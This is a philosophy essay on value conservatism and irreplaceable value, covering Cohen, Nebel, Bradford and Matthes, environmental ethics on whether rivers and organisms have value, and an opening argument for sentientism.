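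The principle also seems too broad. Nebel thinks people would have no reason to make sandcastles and chalk drawings last forever, even if they could. A defender could reply that a sandcastle is valuable partly because it doesn't last. But then we would be letting the sandcastle go because keeping it would make it less valuable, which sounds like caring more about the value than about the sandcastle. Pleasant sensations are a problem too, because they have final value but nobody has a reason to hold on to one when a slightly more pleasant one could replace it.

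Nebel's last problem concerns things that are already gone. Suppose Cohen's Oxford college, All Souls, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that someone could reverse the changes immediately. A conservative would surely want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve whatever exists now, which is the record label. Quigley objects that this is a poor test because the new All Souls also seems worse than the old one, so anyone who wanted the best outcome would restore the old one too. In a fairer test, the new college would be very slightly better. Quigley thinks a conservative would still want the old one back, and that Cohen's principle cannot explain why. Cohen accepted that his view favoured whatever had replaced the original, and counted this as a weakness.

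### Attachment and the good of the thing

Scheffler instead explains the wish to keep things by arguing that valuing something involves becoming attached to it, which gives people a reason to preserve it if it is worth valuing. This accounts for Nebel's cases fairly well, because nobody is attached to a particular pleasant sensation in the way they are to a friend or a painting, and attachment to the old All Souls would outlast the changes. But Nebel thinks there would also be reasons to preserve a great work of art that nobody appreciated, or a distant planet that nobody had ever seen. Quigley replies that concern for remote planets is not part of the ordinary wish to keep things that Cohen wanted to explain.

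On Quigley's version of the view, attachment explains the eraser case and the statue case in the same way. It can even give a reason to create something new. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, down to the furniture, someone who wants to give her a house should build that one, even if a very different house would be slightly better and she would eventually like it slightly more. The dream house has no history, because it hasn't been built yet. If Quigley is right, a shared past is only the most common way of becoming attached to something, and the reason to keep the eraser comes from what its loss would do to Cohen. Quigley adds that the tendency to form such attachments is worth having, because people who are always looking for something better are likely to be miserable.

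Some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and Nebel thinks there is reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, its survival is good for it. His view also explains why reasons to preserve these things don't imply reasons to create them. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Similarly, Nebel thinks that someone who grinds up a sculpture harms it, but if a sculptor never starts work, there is no sculpture to harm.

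This depends on whether anything can be good or bad for a sculpture. Nebel is inclined to think so, but he acknowledges that others would say this only about people and other beings that can feel. If they are right, his principle applies to people and animals but gives no reason to preserve statues and temples. Even if Nebel is right, the principle would also cover a sculpture finished this morning, so it doesn't protect sculptures because of their history.

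### Two histories of the universe

O'Brien (2022), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples do not favour conservatism over standard theories of value that lack any bias towards existing things. He constructs a better test, Mirrored Histories, which compares two histories of the universe. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed, but at a certain moment it ceases to exist for ever. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The past and future are both endless, so the thing exists for equally long in both histories. If the second history is better, that can't be because it contains more of anything valuable.

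People might prefer the second history because they want the thing to exist during their own future. O'Brien therefore has the thing exist throughout the chooser's life in both histories. In one it disappears just after she loses consciousness for the last time, and in the other it appears just before she first becomes conscious. He thinks people who share Cohen's attitude will still prefer the history without the destruction, and that this supports Cohen's principle.

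Quigley accepts that the case isolates the right intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong. Cohen thought that everyone sane was conservative to some degree, but someone with no preference between the two histories would not seem insane. People may also prefer the second history because they like stories that get better more than stories that get worse, which need not have anything to do with keeping things. O'Brien's example is also about existence and destruction. The thing could be a crystal that nobody has ever touched, so a preference for the second history would not show that a thing's past can make it valuable.

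### Adding history to the sum

Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and Cohen presented his conservatism as a challenge to them. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they have a simple reply. If historical significance gives a thing final value, then the old cathedral or the pen Lincoln used may be worth more than anything that could replace it. The traditions of All Souls may also have final value, as well as being good for morale. If a historic building has become a fire hazard, a consequentialist can decide whether to keep it by comparing its total value, including its history, beauty and usefulness, with that of a modern replacement. The building's history counts in favor of keeping it but can be outweighed.

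A conservative could stipulate that the new building is a thousandth of a unit more valuable than the old one, even after counting the old one's history, and say that we should still keep the old one. Consequentialists can answer that people who agree haven't really accepted the stipulation, and want to keep the old building because they still think it is more valuable.

Sass responds on the conservative's behalf that the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create something just as good. Suppose the reason to preserve a cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to build a theme park 95, and the reason to build an equivalent cathedral 90. A town with a cathedral should then keep it rather than replace it with a theme park, but a town with neither should build the theme park. To keep the new cathedral's lack of history from counting against it, Sass supposes that planning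 rules delay the park until the new cathedral would have acquired the same historical significance as an old one. If a thing's value corresponds to the strength of the reason to create it, the first town is right to keep its cathedral even though the theme park would be more valuable.

The weights are invented, so they show only that the position is consistent. Sass supports the position with the example of a war memorial. Demolishing one to make room for rides would be grossly disrespectful, whereas a town that chose in the first place to build the rides and a smaller memorial might not be disrespectful at all. This is plausible, but part of the disrespect is to the people who died in the war, and to that extent the reason to keep the memorial comes from their moral importance, not from the history of the stone.

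Sass also appeals to regret. An artist who paints over a good picture to make a great one may reasonably want to cry over the loss of the first. If an executive moved into a slightly better office and felt the same about his old one, his colleagues would worry about him. Sass explains the difference by saying that we owe respect to things that connect us with our heritage. A consequentialist who recognises several kinds of value could instead say that the great picture probably lacks some of the good one's particular beauties, whereas the new office has everything that was useful about the old one.

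Both sides accept that a thing's history can give it final value, but they disagree about whether the strength of the reason to keep it depends only on how much value it has. Neither side has explained which histories give a thing value, or why.

### When would a substitute do?

Matthes starts by defining a thing as irreplaceable if nothing that might plausibly stand in for it would be valuable in the same way. A new umbrella keeps the rain off as well as a stolen one did, so the stolen one was replaceable. The test concerns the way a thing is valuable, not how bad it would be to destroy it. If two Warhol prints from one series are valuable in the same way, either can replace the other, but it would still be very bad to burn one.

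He uses this test against Cohen. If every distinct bearer of value has extra value as that particular bearer, it is hard to see why umbrellas lack it, since each umbrella is as distinct from other umbrellas as each statue is from other statues. Cohen restricted the extra value to things with intrinsic value, but the only apparent reason for the restriction is that people are happy to replace umbrellas, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

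The restriction doesn't pick out the right things either. If a man in a field of equally beautiful flowers picks a bunch for his partner and a child runs off with it, he can replace it by picking another, even though the first bunch has intrinsic value if beauty does. Other things seem irreplaceable without having any intrinsic value. Matthes borrows Elizabeth Anderson's example of an ugly bracelet that Sharon treasures only because a friend gave it to her. Cohen could say that this is personal value, like that of his eraser, but he couldn't say the same about ancient artefacts, which people value without any personal connection to them.

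Nebel's version of the principle avoids the objection about artefacts because it covers everything with final value. The flowers are also less of a problem than they seem, since they show that beautiful things can be replaceable, but there could still be some reason not to trample them, as Matthes's remark about the Warhols suggests. His complaint about umbrellas is harder to answer, because someone who says that each valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is has said which thing she values but hasn't yet given a reason for valuing it.

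### The desk that was there

A thing's history can be a reason to keep it for its own sake, but only if the history is significant. Everything has a unique past, and Matthes thinks it would be absurd to conclude that everything is irreplaceable. He describes a man who cherishes every object he has ever handled. The man mistakes differences between objects for differences in value.

Matthes argues that things people value for their history need not be irreplaceable. Several heirlooms might matter only because they belonged to the same great-grandmother, in which case one is as good as another. In an example he takes from Christopher Grau, a fan who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played should be content with any of them, but if she wants the one he played at Woodstock, and there is only one, no other guitar will do. Matthes also imagines a world in which objects sometimes divide like cells,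 so that a man looking at his grandfather's ring finds himself holding two, each with the same past. He would have no reason to prefer one ring to the other, but he would still value both for their history.

Being irreplaceable doesn't give a thing historical value either. If the world contained only one umbrella and nobody could make another, it would be irreplaceable but still just a tool. The only key to a lockbox is also irreplaceable, but people value it differently from a great-grandmother's key that no longer opens anything.

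Matthes thinks historical objects matter because they connect us with the past. Nobody can visit eighteenth-century America, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there, and no other desk can now acquire that history. He compares this connection to holding a moon rock after humanity has forgotten how to travel in space. The object must have played a significant part in a significant past, so nobody has a good reason to care about a piece of lint just because it survived the Great Fire of London.

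A sceptic could say that the desk only helps people think about what happened there, and that the thinking is what has value. Matthes replies that people don't treat places this way. Someone who can imagine the Gettysburg battlefield in perfect detail still has a reason to go there. The connection is also more than a feeling. If a museum passed off a replica desk as the original, it could thrill visitors just as much, but they would not have the connection they believed they had.

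It is less clear that the connection gives the desk final value. If people value the desk because it brings them close to the past, they may be valuing it as a means. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answered the same objection about Diana's dress, and their answer could apply to the desk too. But a relic that nobody will ever find will never connect anyone with the past. Anyone who thinks its survival is still good needs a different account of its value.

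### A new Sistine Chapel

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel without hurting anybody. The greatest living architects and artists then build a new chapel and fill it with even more impressive work. The total value in the world returns to what it was, or rises, but there is still reason to be sad because the new chapel doesn't fully make up for the loss. Bradford assumes that such things have final value, meaning value for their own sake, and that some of this value is irreplaceable. The paper tries to explain what that irreplaceability involves.

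Her explanation relies on unrepeatable properties, such as having been painted by Michelangelo. A penny's wear gives it unrepeatable properties too, but they don't make it valuable. A thing's value is irreplaceable only when it comes from properties that nothing new can have.

This seems to require a huge list of basic goods, including being painted by Michelangelo, being part of the Titanic and having belonged to Fred Astaire. Bradford avoids this by putting a general property between a thing's particular history and its value. Being painted by Michelangelo helps to make the ceiling a great work of art and a display of great talent, and these general properties make it valuable. A figure from the Terracotta Army has the unrepeatable property of dating from the Qin dynasty, which makes it an antique, and being an antique makes it good. Many things can share these general properties, so the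 list of basic goods stays short.

The general properties also explain why Michelangelo matters, whereas "it belonged to Diana" doesn't explain why Diana does. But if the ceiling is good because it is a great work of art, another great work of art seems to be good in the same way. A thimble made today will be an antique in four hundred years, just as a seventeenth-century thimble is now. By Matthes's test, the new things could then properly replace the old ones. Bradford would say that the old thimble's value still comes from its having been made in the seventeenth century, and that nothing new can have value from that source. But this makes a difference only if the source of the value matters as well as its kind. If the source does matter, the particular century is more important than the short list of goods suggests.

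Matthes and Bradford also mean different things by "irreplaceable". Suppose two Stradivarius violins are valuable in exactly the same way. Matthes would say neither is irreplaceable, because each could replace the other. Bradford would say both have irreplaceable value, because nobody can make another Stradivarius. Matthes's meaning fits the immediate problem of a museum that loses one of its two violins, since it can still display the other, while Bradford's reflects the fact that the number of these violins can only fall.

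Experiences can have irreplaceable value too. Bradford imagines Nathan watching a sunset with close friends, one of whom is dying, on the last evening they will all spend together. The dying friend's presence shapes how he enjoys the sunset, and she will not be there for another. He has a reason to savour the moment and make it last. A more colourful sunset next week would not replace this experience.

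Bradford distinguishes this kind of value from personal irreplaceable value. A four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator may be irreplaceable to her parents, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to preserve it, whereas Shakespeare's folios do. Like the drawing, Cohen's eraser has personal irreplaceable value. Bradford also thinks people as such have another kind of irreplaceable value, which her account doesn't cover.

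### Why keep things rather than make more?

Goodness is usually a reason to make more of something, but the goodness of the Sistine Chapel seems to be a reason to preserve and cherish it. Bradford's explanation is that nobody can make more paintings by Michelangelo, so the only way to promote that value is to keep the ones that exist.

This explains why nobody has a reason to try to make more of them, but not why people should cherish what they have, or should sometimes preserve it at the cost of a greater total. Bradford says she leaves this for later work. Sass's appeal to respect could help explain it, as could Nebel's claim that destroying a thing is bad for it, but both explanations would also apply to things that people can make more of. Bradford's account also has an odd consequence for the work of living artists. While a painter is alive, she can make more things with the property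 of being painted by her. That property becomes unrepeatable when she dies, so if it is the one that matters, the value of all her pictures becomes irreplaceable at that moment. Bradford could say that other properties, such as dating from the painter's early years, were already unrepeatable.

### How much value, and how irreplaceable

Irreplaceable value can be large or small. Bradford compares Monet's *Water Lilies* with *Make a Wish Cottage*, a sentimental picture by Thomas Kinkade. Both are irreplaceable, but she assumes that the Monet is much more valuable because it is a greater work of art and shows more talent. If a demon threatened to destroy the Kinkade unless someone lived on thin gruel for the rest of her life, that person should let the demon destroy it. Her well-being is worth more, even though the painting is irreplaceable and her lost pleasures are not. But Bradford thinks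 many people would accept lower well-being to save the Monet.

Bradford calls this the amount of irreplaceable value and distinguishes it from the degree of irreplaceability, which depends on how many things have the unrepeatable property. She uses this distinction to explain why people would have much stronger reasons to protect the last Stradivarius violin than any one of 650. The last one would sound no better, so its amount of value would be the same, but its degree of irreplaceability would be higher.

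Bradford draws the relationship between the number of things and the degree as a curve that resembles *y* = 1/*x*. The table uses exactly this formula and gives each violin an arbitrary 100 units of value. The figures are only illustrative, since Bradford gives none.

| Violins left | Value of each | Total value | Degree of irreplaceability (1/*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 100 | 65,000 | about 0.0015 |
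| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Losing one violin out of 650 barely changes the degree for the others, but losing one of the last two doubles it for the one left. Bradford can accept this without implying that anyone has a reason to destroy the other violins, because a higher degree does not make the last violin more valuable. It only strengthens the reasons to protect it.

Bradford's degrees of irreplaceability differ from uniqueness, though a critic might equate the two because the number of similar things still affects how strongly people should protect each one. A misshapen toothbrush is one of a kind, but it has no degree of irreplaceability, because no unrepeatable property makes it valuable. A perfect new copy of the last Stradivarius would not lower the original's degree of irreplaceability, because Stradivari didn't make the copy.

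Deciding which things to count is harder. There are about 650 Stradivari violins. Suppose that ten of them date from the same year and that a famous soloist played just one of those ten at her first concert. The degree for that violin is about 0.0015 if we count all Stradivari violins, 0.1 if we count those from that year, and 1 if we count only the one she played at that concert. The same problem arises with Hendrix's guitars, since a fan might want any guitar he played or only the one from Woodstock. To choose what to count, we would first have to know which parts of an instrument's history make it valuable, and Bradford takes that for granted.

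## If a unique history is enough, does every natural process qualify?

A violin's history includes the concerts where soloists played it, but also every shelf it has stood on and every speck of dust that has settled on it. Rivers and puddles have histories just as detailed. Anyone who says that a thing matters because nothing else has its history therefore faces an objection:

1. If a thing has a history that nothing else has, that is enough to give it moral value.
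2. Every river, storm and worn penny has a history that nothing else has.
3. Therefore every river, storm and worn penny has moral value.

In this argument, "moral value" means final value that gives everyone some reason to protect the thing that has it. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 3 to be consistent. Most people find 3 absurd, at least for the penny, and conclude that 1 is false. Refuting a claim by deriving something absurd from it is called a reductio.

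Premise 2 is hard to deny. If the universe is so large that everything in it has exact duplicates, as Bostrom considered, then this penny's history is not unique, because some distant penny has exactly the same one. But it would be strange if this penny were worthless only because it had a duplicate in another galaxy. Some philosophers instead reject premise 1 and say that a unique history is not enough. Others accept much of the conclusion and deny that it is absurd, at least for rivers and forests.

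### Proliferation and ubiquity

Matthes calls his version of the objection the proliferation problem. If having a particular history were enough to make a thing irreplaceable in a way that matters, everything would be irreplaceable in that way. His umbrella example raised the same problem for Cohen. If the fact that an umbrella is the particular thing it is were a reason to treasure it, there would be an equally good reason to treasure any other umbrella.

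A defender could deny that reasons work this way and say that we have a reason to treasure this umbrella because it is this particular one, but no such reason to treasure the next. Matthes grants that this would stop the proliferation, but then nothing explains why one umbrella is special and the other isn't. The claim also conflicts with universalizability, the requirement to judge relevantly similar cases alike.

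Bradford calls her version the problem of ubiquity. It concerns things that are plainly good, unlike the penny, whose unrepeatable scratches don't make it valuable. Someone who skips dessert today can make up for the lost pleasure with dessert tomorrow, but no new building could make up for the loss of the Sistine Chapel in the same way. If every good thing owes its goodness partly to facts that can never recur, however, the dessert is irreplaceable too, and irreplaceability no longer distinguishes the chapel from it.

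Both versions differ slightly from the reductio. A penny could be irreplaceable and still worth nothing, and Bradford asks about things that everyone agrees are valuable. The replies still apply, because they all require a history to do more than differ from other histories.

### The prince's rose

Raz (2001), in *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, develops his reply through Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The prince believes his rose is the only one in the world until he comes to a garden full of roses that look just like her, and he lies down and cries. Later he realises that she is still special to him, because she is the one he has watered, sheltered and listened to. He tells the other roses that they are beautiful but empty.

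Every rose in that garden also has a unique history, with its own caterpillars and weather. If a unique history were enough, none of them would be empty. The prince's rose is special to him because of the kind of history she has, one she shares with him.

Raz says that everything is irreplaceable in some respects and replaceable in others. A property that only one thing can have makes that thing irreplaceable in the relevant sense only if the property helps make the thing and the attachment to it valuable. His example is a first child, since no later child can be the first. Being first gives the relationship a special flavour if the parents and child get on well, but it may make things worse if they get on badly, so it isn't a source of value by itself. Raz also denies that people in such cases value uniqueness, because if they did, any other unique thing would be an equally good substitute.

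This reply works for things that people are attached to. Raz thinks an attachment is normally worth having only if its object is suitable, so a lifelong devotion to a lucky penny might be worth nothing. He gives no general test of what is suitable. Because he is explaining how things come to mean something to particular people, his account doesn't settle whether a river that nobody has ever seen has any value.

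Matthes extends the reply to things that nobody has a personal tie to. The forger Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as Vermeers, though they are authentic Van Meegerens. Someone who complains that a picture isn't a real Vermeer, without knowing why that would matter, is like someone who complains that a painted horse isn't a real zebra. On this view, historical facts count only after we identify a value that they contribute to. If so, Premise 1 is false, because many unique histories contribute to no value.

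The reply depends on which values we start with. Matthes quotes the philosopher Arthur Danto, who said that things become historically significant through their relation to something that people take an interest in, "for whatever reason". If any interest is enough, a club of penny enthusiasts could make every worn penny significant, and the proliferation would start again. Matthes avoids this by requiring the interest to be justified. But then we need some reason other than a unique history to explain why an interest in old desks is justified and an interest in old pennies isn't, since every desk and every penny has its own history.

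### Dust in a cloud and dirt on a chair

Bradford tests her own reply on Nathan's sunset, at first leaving out the dying friend. The sunset's beauty depends on its colours and the texture of its clouds, and perhaps no other sunset will have exactly these. She answers that colours are a standard example of properties that can recur. This shade of tangerine may never appear beside that shade of cerise again, but the laws of nature presumably allow two sunsets to be exactly alike. Even if they didn't, she says, the sunset's value would be irreplaceable only if the properties themselves, not just their combination, were unrepeatable.

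That last step is doubtful. If the laws of nature ruled out a second sunset with this combination, then having this combination would seem to be an unrepeatable property. Bradford replies in a note that the property of "having an unreinstantiable combination of properties" can recur. This is true, since many sunsets could each have some unrepeatable combination, but the objection was about the particular combination Nathan is looking at.

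The dust in the clouds is a harder case for Bradford. The particles that give the clouds their texture have drifted all over the planet, and no new particle can have the same past. The particles help make the sunset beautiful, so its beauty depends partly on things with unrepeatable histories. Since there is dust almost everywhere, the same is true of practically everything good. Bradford answers that facts that help explain a thing's value can be central or peripheral to the explanation. If we swapped the dust for similar dust with a different past, the sunset would be just as beautiful, so the dust's past is peripheral. She holds that only central facts can make value irreplaceable.

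Dirt can be central to the value of other things. Bradford describes an early nineteenth-century chair in the style of the Shakers, a religious community famous for plain furniture. Generations of household use have given the wood an elegant patina, which would be fake if the dirt had built up in the last few years. The dust in clouds is ancient too, but so are all atoms, which are billions of years old. Bradford argues that the dirt on the chair matters because it has clung to this one object for two centuries. She adds that a cloud might also be very special if it had held together for that long.

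A river that has been cutting the same gorge for a million years is more like the chair than the cloud. If engineers had blasted the gorge out last year, it would be a fake in much the same way that a new patina is. So the gorge's history can pass Bradford's test, as long as being ancient or natural makes a gorge good in the first place. The test can't establish that, because it separates central facts from peripheral ones only once we have accepted that the thing is valuable and know roughly why.

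### How central is central enough?

Once the dying friend is back in the story, Nathan's sunset passes the test, because her company is central to what makes the experience good. An objector might say that we would then have a reason to make the evening last forever, if we could. Bradford doesn't find this absurd, because people do wish for that at such moments, though there may be stronger reasons against it. She also accepts that irreplaceable value may be more common than it first seemed, which concedes part of the problem of ubiquity.

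It is unclear how much Bradford has conceded. Suppose the friend is moving abroad rather than dying, or is healthy and lives next door, and this is an ordinary evening. Nathan will never again be with these friends at this time in their lives, and their company still shapes how he enjoys the sunset, though less than if one of them were dying. Parents could say the same about any afternoon with a small child. Bradford thinks there is a threshold but leaves open how central and how numerous the unrepeatable facts must be. A low threshold would make most of what people enjoy together irreplaceable, while a high one might exclude the value of the chair, since much of it comes from the chair's shape and colour.

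Vagueness alone wouldn't be a serious objection, because most useful distinctions have unclear cases. A worse problem is that an antique's particular history also looks peripheral, because a similar history would give it the same value. The dust's past is peripheral because similar dust with a different past would do just as well. Likewise, the chair's patina would be just as fine if the chair had stood in a different house for the same two centuries, and a thimble from 1650 is no more of an antique than one from 1640.

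If we replace the history with something very different, such as dirt from last year, the value is lost. But this shows only that a long history of household use is central to the value, and a new chair can acquire one in time, just as a new thimble will become an antique. Michelangelo's ceiling is a better example for Bradford because, if nobody else could have painted it, no similar history could replace its own.

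### Is history still a ground of value?

Even if a history counts only when it contributes to some other value, it can create value in a thing rather than just enhance value the thing already has. Matthes gives the example of a cracked piece of pottery that seems worthless on its own but becomes important when people learn that it came from Machu Picchu. The piece is valuable because of where it came from. On Bradford's account too, unrepeatable facts give a thing the general features that make it good, so they belong to the ground of its value.

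These replies still ground value in history, but they give up the claim that a history makes a thing valuable because nothing else has it. The pottery would still connect people with a lost way of life if archaeologists found a thousand more pieces in the same kitchen, all with much the same past. An object's particular history can still determine whether it has the value and whether anything else could take its place. That gives someone a reason to keep the real pottery rather than a replica, but it doesn't support the view that being one of a kind makes a thing matter.

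Premise 1 is now only the claim that the right kind of history can make a thing valuable. Anyone who applies this claim to a river has to explain why a natural history is the right kind.

### Dunes, hammers and species

Robert Elliot argued in his 1982 paper *Faking Nature* that a landscape's natural origin can be part of its value. He considered a mining company that offers to dig up some dunes and then put everything back as it was. Elliot compared the restored dunes to a forged painting, because they would lack the natural origin of the original dunes even if no visitor could tell the difference. He did not claim that everything natural is good, since disease is natural too.

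On this view, the relevant history is an unbroken natural origin, which all untouched dunes share. So Elliot's argument gives a reason to prefer wild dunes to restored ones, but not to treat each dune as irreplaceable. The comparison with forgery is also imperfect. A forged Vermeer is worth less partly because it isn't Vermeer's achievement, but wild dunes aren't anyone's achievement either. Elliot therefore needs a separate reason why it matters that wind and waves, rather than a mining company, shaped the landscape.

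John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Andrew Light, in their 2008 book *Environmental Values*, say that human-made substitutes can't replace natural objects because these have value for the particular history they embody. They compare this with the value of a hammer with a loose head, handed down to its owner from his great-grandfather, who used it to make the table where the owner now sits. Matthes objects that they contrast valuing things for their properties with valuing them as individuals, but then say that the value of individuals lies in their history, which is also a property. Since everything has a particular history, we still need to know which histories are significant. The hammer's history matters because of its connection to a family. A river's history could matter in a similar way if people have lived beside it for centuries, but not if the river is on an island where nobody has ever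 lived.

Matthes suggests that living things might get part of their value from the stretch of evolution they represent. Conservationists might have to choose between saving one species that has evolved separately for a very long time and saving four species that share most of their evolutionary history with one another and with six others. They should save the four if they want to save as many species as possible, but they may have to save the one if they want to preserve distinctive lines of descent. This approach gives history weight without making every animal irreplaceable, because members of the same species share that history. It assumes that evolutionary history is worth preserving, and it doesn't give value to storms, because they have no evolutionary history.

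### Lives that defend themselves

In *Respect for Nature*, Paul Taylor held that every organism matters, though not because of its history. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, explains Taylor's idea that each organism is a "teleological centre of life". Its capacities work together so that it has a good of its own, which it pursues whether or not it feels anything. Taylor concluded that all organisms have equal inherent worth. His theory therefore covers oak trees and bacteria, but it gives no worth of this kind to rivers, storms or pennies, because they are not organisms.

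Under Taylor's principles, organisms have equal inherent worth, but other values can outweigh it. Anderson points out that the principles would let people destroy a prairie dog town to build a library if there were no better site, because a high level of culture is so important. Louis Lombardi suggested that organisms with a wider range of capacities have more worth, but Taylor replied that worth depends on how an organism's capacities work together, not how many it has. Anderson suggests treating inherent worth as a minimum condition for counting morally and using other values to settle conflicts.

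It is a biological fact that an oak has a good of its own, but Taylor recognised that nothing about how to treat the oak follows from this fact alone. If having a good of one's own only requires something like a goal, thermostats might also qualify under a loose definition of goals.

Holmes Rolston went further than Taylor. *The Moral Worth of Creatures* (Benzoni, 2009) traces how he extended value from flowers to whole landscapes. A trillium, a small woodland flower, uses water and light to defend its own life. Rolston thought this was enough to give it intrinsic value, even if no conscious being ever existed. If living things are valuable, he argued, then so is the natural system that produces them. He called this "systemic value", because the system produces value without owning any. Rivers and canyons can have value too, as products of the same creative process. So Rolston accepted much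 of the reductio's conclusion, but not premise 1. On his view, a canyon matters because nature made it, which is true of every canyon but not of a penny made in a mint.

Benzoni notes that this whole argument depends on the value of organisms. The step from organisms to the system also seems weak, because something that produces valuable things may be valuable only as a means, as a printing press is. Benzoni mainly objects to the idea that people owe something to whatever defends its own life. Thomas Aquinas agreed that every creature is good and tries to preserve itself, yet he thought that people may use animals however they like. Aquinas was surely wrong about animals, but he wasn't contradicting himself. Someone could therefore accept everything Rolston says about the trillium and still deny that it has any moral claim on us. More examples of organisms defending themselves would not establish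 such a claim.

### Experience in everything

Benzoni tries to fill it with Alfred North Whitehead's process philosophy. On this theory, the basic units of reality are momentary events, and each is a subject of experience, whether it is a moment in a person's life or in an electron's existence. Each event takes in earlier events and combines them in a way they don't fully determine. The past is therefore part of every event, but events matter because they are subjects. Benzoni concludes that anything with some degree of freedom deserves moral consideration, though its experience can range from trivial to enormously rich. Owe and colleagues mention a related proposal by Philip Goff that a consciousness permeates the universe, in which case the universe itself or every particle might be a moral subject.

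Even if Benzoni is right that a worn penny consists of subjects of experience, it doesn't follow that the penny itself matters. Whitehead called everyday objects "societies" of such subjects, and a society of subjects need not be a subject, just as a crowd can contain people in pain without itself feeling pain. A river is presumably also a society. But Whitehead said the same about the bodies of animals, so process philosophers need to explain why a dog has a single point of view and a river doesn't.

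Benzoni also argues that things without experience are impossible. He says that a purely negative claim such as "nothing exists" is meaningless because no possible experience could confirm it, and he counts "entities without experience exist" as such a claim. But someone who says that a pebble has no experience is also saying that there is a pebble, with a certain weight and hardness. Their claim seems closer to "there is no elephant in the room", which Benzoni accepts as meaningful because it implies that there is a room.

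"Feeling" also has an unusual meaning in this theory. An electron feels its surroundings when they affect it and it integrates their effects, which does not require consciousness. This does not imply that anything feels good or bad to the electron. Benzoni adds that every creature aims at creativity and that people ought to promote the conditions for it. Someone could believe that electrons are subjects and still reject this separate moral claim.

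### Ecologists and the value of ecosystems

In 2024, 33 ecologists published the Conguillío Statement, which asks ecologists to consider "the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems". Newman, in *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, replies that the idea of intrinsic value is easy to defend only if it means that some people value ecosystems for their own sake. J. Baird Callicott held a view of this kind. He thought nothing could have value without someone to value it, but that people can value a forest for itself and not just for the pleasure it gives them. Benzoni thinks this leads to relativism, and on such a view it is hard to say what is wrong with destroying a forest that nobody cares about.

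Newman thinks a stronger claim, one that creates duties for everybody, faces a dilemma. Either all intrinsic value depends on features such as sentience, interests or a unified welfare, in which case ecosystems have none, or it has several independent sources, and we need a way to decide between them. Imagine that officials protect a rainforest for its own sake by banning clearing and restricting hunting. An Indigenous community has lived there for generations by small-scale clearing and hunting, and its members see the forest as their home and ancestor. If the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, we can't tell from that alone which should take priority.

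The conflict doesn't show that the forest lacks value. Liberty and safety also conflict, and there is no agreed formula for comparing them, yet hardly anyone concludes that one of them is worthless. Newman concludes only that ecologists shouldn't treat the intrinsic value of ecosystems as a settled foundation for policy. The other half of the dilemma assumes that only something with a welfare, or something similar, can give everyone reasons to protect it. Shakespeare's folios have no welfare, but Bradford thinks everyone has a reason to preserve them. If she is right, everyone could have a reason to preserve an ancient forest too.

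Morito (2003), in *Intrinsic Value*, wants to protect nature but thinks the concept of intrinsic value hinders this. He traces the concept to a tradition running from Socrates to Kant, in which persons are self-contained and separate from their surroundings. The concept therefore suits ecosystems badly, since everything in them depends on everything else. This is a good objection to Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. It is much weaker against the view that a gorge is valuable because of its past, since that past includes the rain, the rock and everything else that shaped it.

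### Can anyone wrong a river?

Suppose a river has final value because it is ancient and no human made it. Everyone then has some reason not to dam it, though the need for electricity or flood control might outweigh that reason. It doesn't follow that the river has moral status. Newman groups natural landmarks with works of art, which can have final value without moral status.

Someone could presumably wrong a river only if things could go well or badly for it, and it is hard to say what that would involve. A trillium wilts and dies without water, and a botanist can say what it needs. But when a flood cuts a new channel and the old bed dries out, there seems to be no fact about whether the river was harmed or simply moved. A dam can be very bad for the salmon and for the people who catch them, but "bad for the river" may only mean that it stops being the kind of river that was worth protecting.

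Nebel thinks that destroying a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, and he could say the same about a river. But the environmental ethicist Ernest Partridge, whom Benzoni quotes, says that nothing can matter to a being that has no feeling or awareness. Taylor and Rolston deny that moral worth requires feeling, but their main arguments are about organisms, which have lives to defend. A process philosopher could say that the river contains countless subjects of experience, but then those subjects would be the victims, rather than the river. If a mining company destroys a gorge that took a million years to form, none of these arguments shows that it owes the gorge anything, though it may have done something terrible and may owe a great deal to the people and animals who lived there.

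## Is the capacity to feel what makes a being matter?

Many philosophers think a being has moral status because it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, nobody can wrong a gorge, even by mining it, because it has no feelings to hurt. Nearly two centuries after Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, Peter Singer turned his question into a general principle. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, quotes Singer's claim that sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others".

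### From interests to feelings

The argument for this principle has four steps:

1. A being has moral status only if it has interests that others ought to take into account.
2. It has such interests only if things can go well or badly for it.
3. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad.
4. Therefore only beings that can have such experiences have moral status.

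The steps follow an argument in van der Deijl's *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), except that his version refers to consciousness in general. The converse claim is easier to accept. A dog in pain has an interest in the pain stopping, so the capacity to feel pain seems to be enough for moral status. Philosophers call the two claims together sentientism.

Melting down a worn penny destroys a history that no other coin has, but it isn't bad for the penny, because nothing is good or bad for a penny. A dam may end something that took a million years to form, but the river doesn't suffer or miss anything. Premise 3 excludes both the penny and the river, however unique their histories are.

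Premise 3 is also the one that critics attack. People say that oil is good for an engine and water is good for an oak. Sentientists reply that neither is a subject who could be better off, though Paul Taylor would have said that the oak's own good is enough. Knowledge and achievement are a harder case for sentientists. Many theories of welfare count them as good for whoever has them, and van der Deijl points out that a computer seems able to know things and to beat the best human player at Go. If these are real benefits to the computer, premise 3 is false.

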